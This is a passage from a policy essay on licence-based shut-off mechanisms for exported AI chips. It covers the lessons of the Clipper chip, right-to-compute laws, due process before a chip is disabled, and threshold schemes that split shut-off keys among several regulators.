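Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found the flaw that year. A Clipper chip would not unscramble a call until it had received a valid block of data from the other chip. But it checked validity with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about that many attempts. The call would then be strongly encrypted, but the block would be useless to investigators.

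Blaze found a weakness in the part of Clipper that was supposed to guarantee the government's access. He did not break its secret encryption algorithm, which a government-appointed panel had already reviewed and praised.

NVIDIA has cited Clipper's flaws as evidence that a backdoor lets malicious people tamper with a system. Blaze's discovery is better evidence that users can escape a control the government has built into their equipment. For AI chips, the equivalent would be a smuggler forging licences rather than an enemy shutting down a hospital. Clipper's particular mistake is easy to avoid, since nobody could guess a modern digital signature in 65,536 attempts.

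Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the final blow to the chip, but officials kept trying to get access to encrypted messages for at least two more years. New versions in 1995 and 1996, which critics called Clipper II and Clipper III, would have let certified private companies hold the keys and offered looser export rules to participating software makers. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the deciding factor was industry's warning that the policy would limit the global growth of American technology companies. The two explanations fit together fairly well, because a technical flaw could defeat one chip without stopping officials from proposing a better one. EFF describes Clipper as dead by 1996, and in 1999 the government removed almost all restrictions on exporting encryption in retail products.

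### Where the comparison fails

Clipper gave the government a way to listen to private conversations, and anyone who used a telephone could understand and resent that. A basic operating licence would only measure how much a chip had been used, so it's unlikely that 80% of Americans would form an opinion about it.

Clipper also had free competitors such as PGP, a program anyone could download that encrypted messages without giving the government a key. Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one system the government could read. Advanced AI chips have no free substitute, so a smuggler would have to defeat the shut-off or buy a weaker chip from someone else.

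The voluntary Clipper scheme collapsed partly because few companies took part. AT&T was the only one that ever produced a full Clipper product. With AI chips, however, the government could make a shut-off a condition of export, which would leave companies that want foreign sales little choice.

An AI shut-off is also more worrying than Clipper because a chip may stop working without a licence, whereas a tapped phone still works. Investigators needed legal authority for each Clipper wiretap, while the designs for chip licences mostly leave the decision to shut off a chip to a regulator.

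### The Center for Data Innovation's argument

In January 2024 the think tanks RAND and CNAS each proposed building controls into AI chips. Two months later, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes new regulation of AI, published Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*. Castro argued that such controls would raise the price of American chips without benefiting buyers, and that users at home and abroad would worry that the government could unilaterally shut down their computing clusters. He pointed out that American officials were already alarmed that China might remotely disable cars and port cranes in the United States, and would be outraged if another country openly tried to do the same.

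The charge of hypocrisy is Castro's best point. His claim about price is weaker because he gives no estimate, and later designs are meant to add only 1% or 2% to costs in typical cases. He also argued that export controls were a dubious policy because China was building its own chips. That is an argument against the controls themselves, and a government that intends to keep them still has to decide how to enforce them.

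RAND had also suggested a "fixed set", which Castro called much narrower and less controversial than licences. It would let a chip communicate only with an approved group of other chips, or at a limited speed, so that smugglers could not combine many small machines into a supercomputer. Because a fixed set would not need renewing, it would avoid most of the objections to giving an official the power to switch chips off.

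### The right to compute

Montana's governor signed the first "right to compute" law on 16 April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing equipment for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a "compelling government interest". American courts apply a very similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that limit constitutional rights, and governments often fail it.

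The act defines computing equipment to include hardware, and government actions to include permits and conditions. A state rule requiring operating licences in AI chips would therefore probably have to pass the test. The act protects only lawful use, so a smuggler could not rely on it, but a lawful owner could object that the licence burdened everyone to catch a few criminals.

The act binds only state and local government, however, and expressly does not override federal law, so it could not stop the Commerce Department from requiring a shut-off. A later Montana legislature could also repeal the act or pass an exception.

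The bill's original title, still visible in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), included "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". Legislators replaced that with a requirement for a risk-management policy. Even some people who wanted to protect computing from the government evidently thought a shut-off might be sensible in a power plant.

Supporters elsewhere have had little success:

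- New Hampshire's House rejected a constitutional amendment in January 2026, according to LegiList's *CACR 6* (2025). It would have been harder to repeal than an ordinary law.
- The same chamber passed a bill in March, but the Senate sent it to "interim study" in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The bill based the right on privacy as well as on property and free expression, which would have made it more useful against monitoring than Montana's act.
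- An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill on 10 June 2026, and FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025) shows no later vote. The committee's text, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, binds state agencies and local governments but expressly leaves out the legislature, which could still require a shut-off itself.

South Carolina and Virginia legislators have proposed similar bills, but Montana appears to be the only state that has enacted one.

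The movement seems to have more support among policy groups than among the public. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model laws for state legislators, offers a template, which its *Communications and Technology* lists among its main policies for 2026. The New Hampshire bill drew 11 submissions in favour and 96 against, according to NH Cornerstone's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). People who submit testimony aren't a representative sample, but a gun bill would surely have attracted more than 11 supporters. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which defends local governments' powers, sees "corporate special interests" behind the bills. She offers no direct evidence in Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026), although large technology companies would clearly benefit.

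The bills' supporters have a principle that could outlast any company's interests. Barkley and Chinault argue in *Right to Compute Explained* that governments should punish harmful conduct and leave the capacity to compute alone. Montana's Senate Republicans went further, declaring that "Computation is speech", according to Schmauch in *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*. That slogan has some legal basis, since a federal judge ruled in a 1996 case about encryption exports that source code was speech. But publishing a program is different from running one on 100,000 chips, and a court might well treat a limit on the chips as a rule about equipment rather than about speech.

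### Monitoring of lawful computing

The CNAS proposal would meter a chip's use and also let outsiders verify the amount of computation or the dataset behind a particular training run. Castro notes that an operator who refused to report this might not get its licence renewed. The threat of a shut-off would then make monitoring very hard to refuse, even for an operator doing nothing wrong. A newspaper training a model on leaked government documents, for example, would have good reason to worry about being monitored.

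One reply is that data-centre chips are not personal devices. This addresses the fear that officials would inspect somebody's laptop, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing from any controls. The reply is less reassuring for people who rent computing power, because their private work also runs on data-centre chips. They need limits on what the chip reports, which FlexHEG's designers have tried to provide.

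Businesses have some protection too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required hotels to show police their guest records on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A cloud company could make a similar argument about records of its customers' computing, though courts give the government more freedom when national security is involved.

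### Shut-off without a hearing

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process someone is owed by weighing the person's potential loss, the risk of a mistake and how much a better procedure would reduce it, and the government's interests. An operator with 100,000 chips could lose millions of dollars in a day or two, so it would have a strong claim to a hearing before the government disabled its chips.

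The government can sometimes seize property before giving the owner notice or a hearing. In *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed officials in Puerto Rico to seize a yacht this way after police had found marijuana on board, partly because the yacht could have sailed away. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Court held that the government must normally provide notice and a hearing before seizing a house, which can't be moved. A smuggled chip on its way abroad is like the yacht, but a registered chip in an Ohio data centre is much more like the house, unless someone is using it to do serious harm at that moment.

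Limiting the shut-off to narrow triggers would not answer this objection. Even if a rule allowed shut-offs only for stolen chips, someone would have to decide whether a particular chip was stolen, and an innocent owner would need a procedure for disputing that decision. Sastry and colleagues recommend "substantive and procedural safeguards" for all controls on compute, but the details would matter a great deal.

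Expiring licences could provide time for a hearing. If a licence lasted eight days, the authority could announce on the first day that it did not intend to renew, and the owner could go to a judge while the chips were still running. If the authority instead stopped answering renewal requests without explanation, the chips would halt and the owner would then have to work out why.

None of this would help foreign owners much. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. Foreign owners are therefore less likely than American owners to get a hearing unless Congress or a contract gives them one, even though they are the most likely to own a chip with a compulsory shut-off.

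### From exported chips to domestic ones

The current chip bill exempts chips in the United States, but the history of encryption shows how an export rule can affect people at home. In the early 1990s Americans could legally make, sell and use strong encryption inside the country. Blaze recalls that the export rules still discouraged companies from building it into their products. Americans ended up with weaker security as a result.

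A shut-off designed for exports could spread in the same way if chipmakers put it in every model they sold. This wouldn't be inevitable, since companies could leave the function disabled in chips for American customers. But the technology would already be built, which is usually a practical obstacle to a new mandate, and a future Congress would only need to require companies to switch it on.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, though the companies would have controlled the shut-off, not the state. Barkley and Chinault still see the bill as a dangerous precedent, because a legislature that regulates the biggest computing projects can later lower the threshold. They imagine a family needing special approval to run a powerful home server.

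Compute controls could eventually extend to home computers, though that sounds far-fetched for now. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms and hardware could make compute controls less effective, and that some dangerous models may need little compute. If a model that needs a data centre today could run on a home server in ten years, a government worried about the model would be tempted to regulate the server. Legislators could then remove the exclusion for small-scale computing that protects ordinary users.

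Narrow triggers are most useful against this kind of expansion. Congress could limit shut-offs to chips that a court had found to be stolen or illegally exported, so that officials would need a new law to shut off chips for any other reason. Sastry and colleagues would use compute-based controls only for risks that justify acting before any harm has happened. That principle is sensible but much vaguer than a list of offences, and an official could stretch it to cover many uses of AI.

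### Requiring several parties to agree

Another way to prevent abuse is to require several parties to agree to a shut-off. This could stop one official from acting alone, though it would do nothing about monitoring. But if chips depend on expiring licences, requiring every regulator to sign each renewal would let any one of them cause a shut-off by refusing.

In general, if *n* regulators hold keys and a renewal needs *k* signatures, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them must refuse in order to stop a chip. A smuggler needs to steal *k* keys to forge a licence. With three regulators, the choices are:

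| Signatures needed to renew | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Keys a smuggler must steal |
|---|---|---|
| Three | One | Three |
| Two | Two | Two |
| One | Three | One |

Any change that better protects owners against a hostile regulator also makes smuggling easier. Requiring signatures from two of three regulators would work here too, but only if the regulators are really independent. Splitting the Clipper chip's keys between two agencies did little to calm its critics, because both agencies answered to the president.

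A court would be a more credible keyholder. To prevent an unjustified shut-off that every regulator wanted, the court would have to be able to renew a licence with its signature alone. A smuggler who stole only the court's key could then renew licences too, so the court would have to guard its key at least as well as the regulators guarded theirs.
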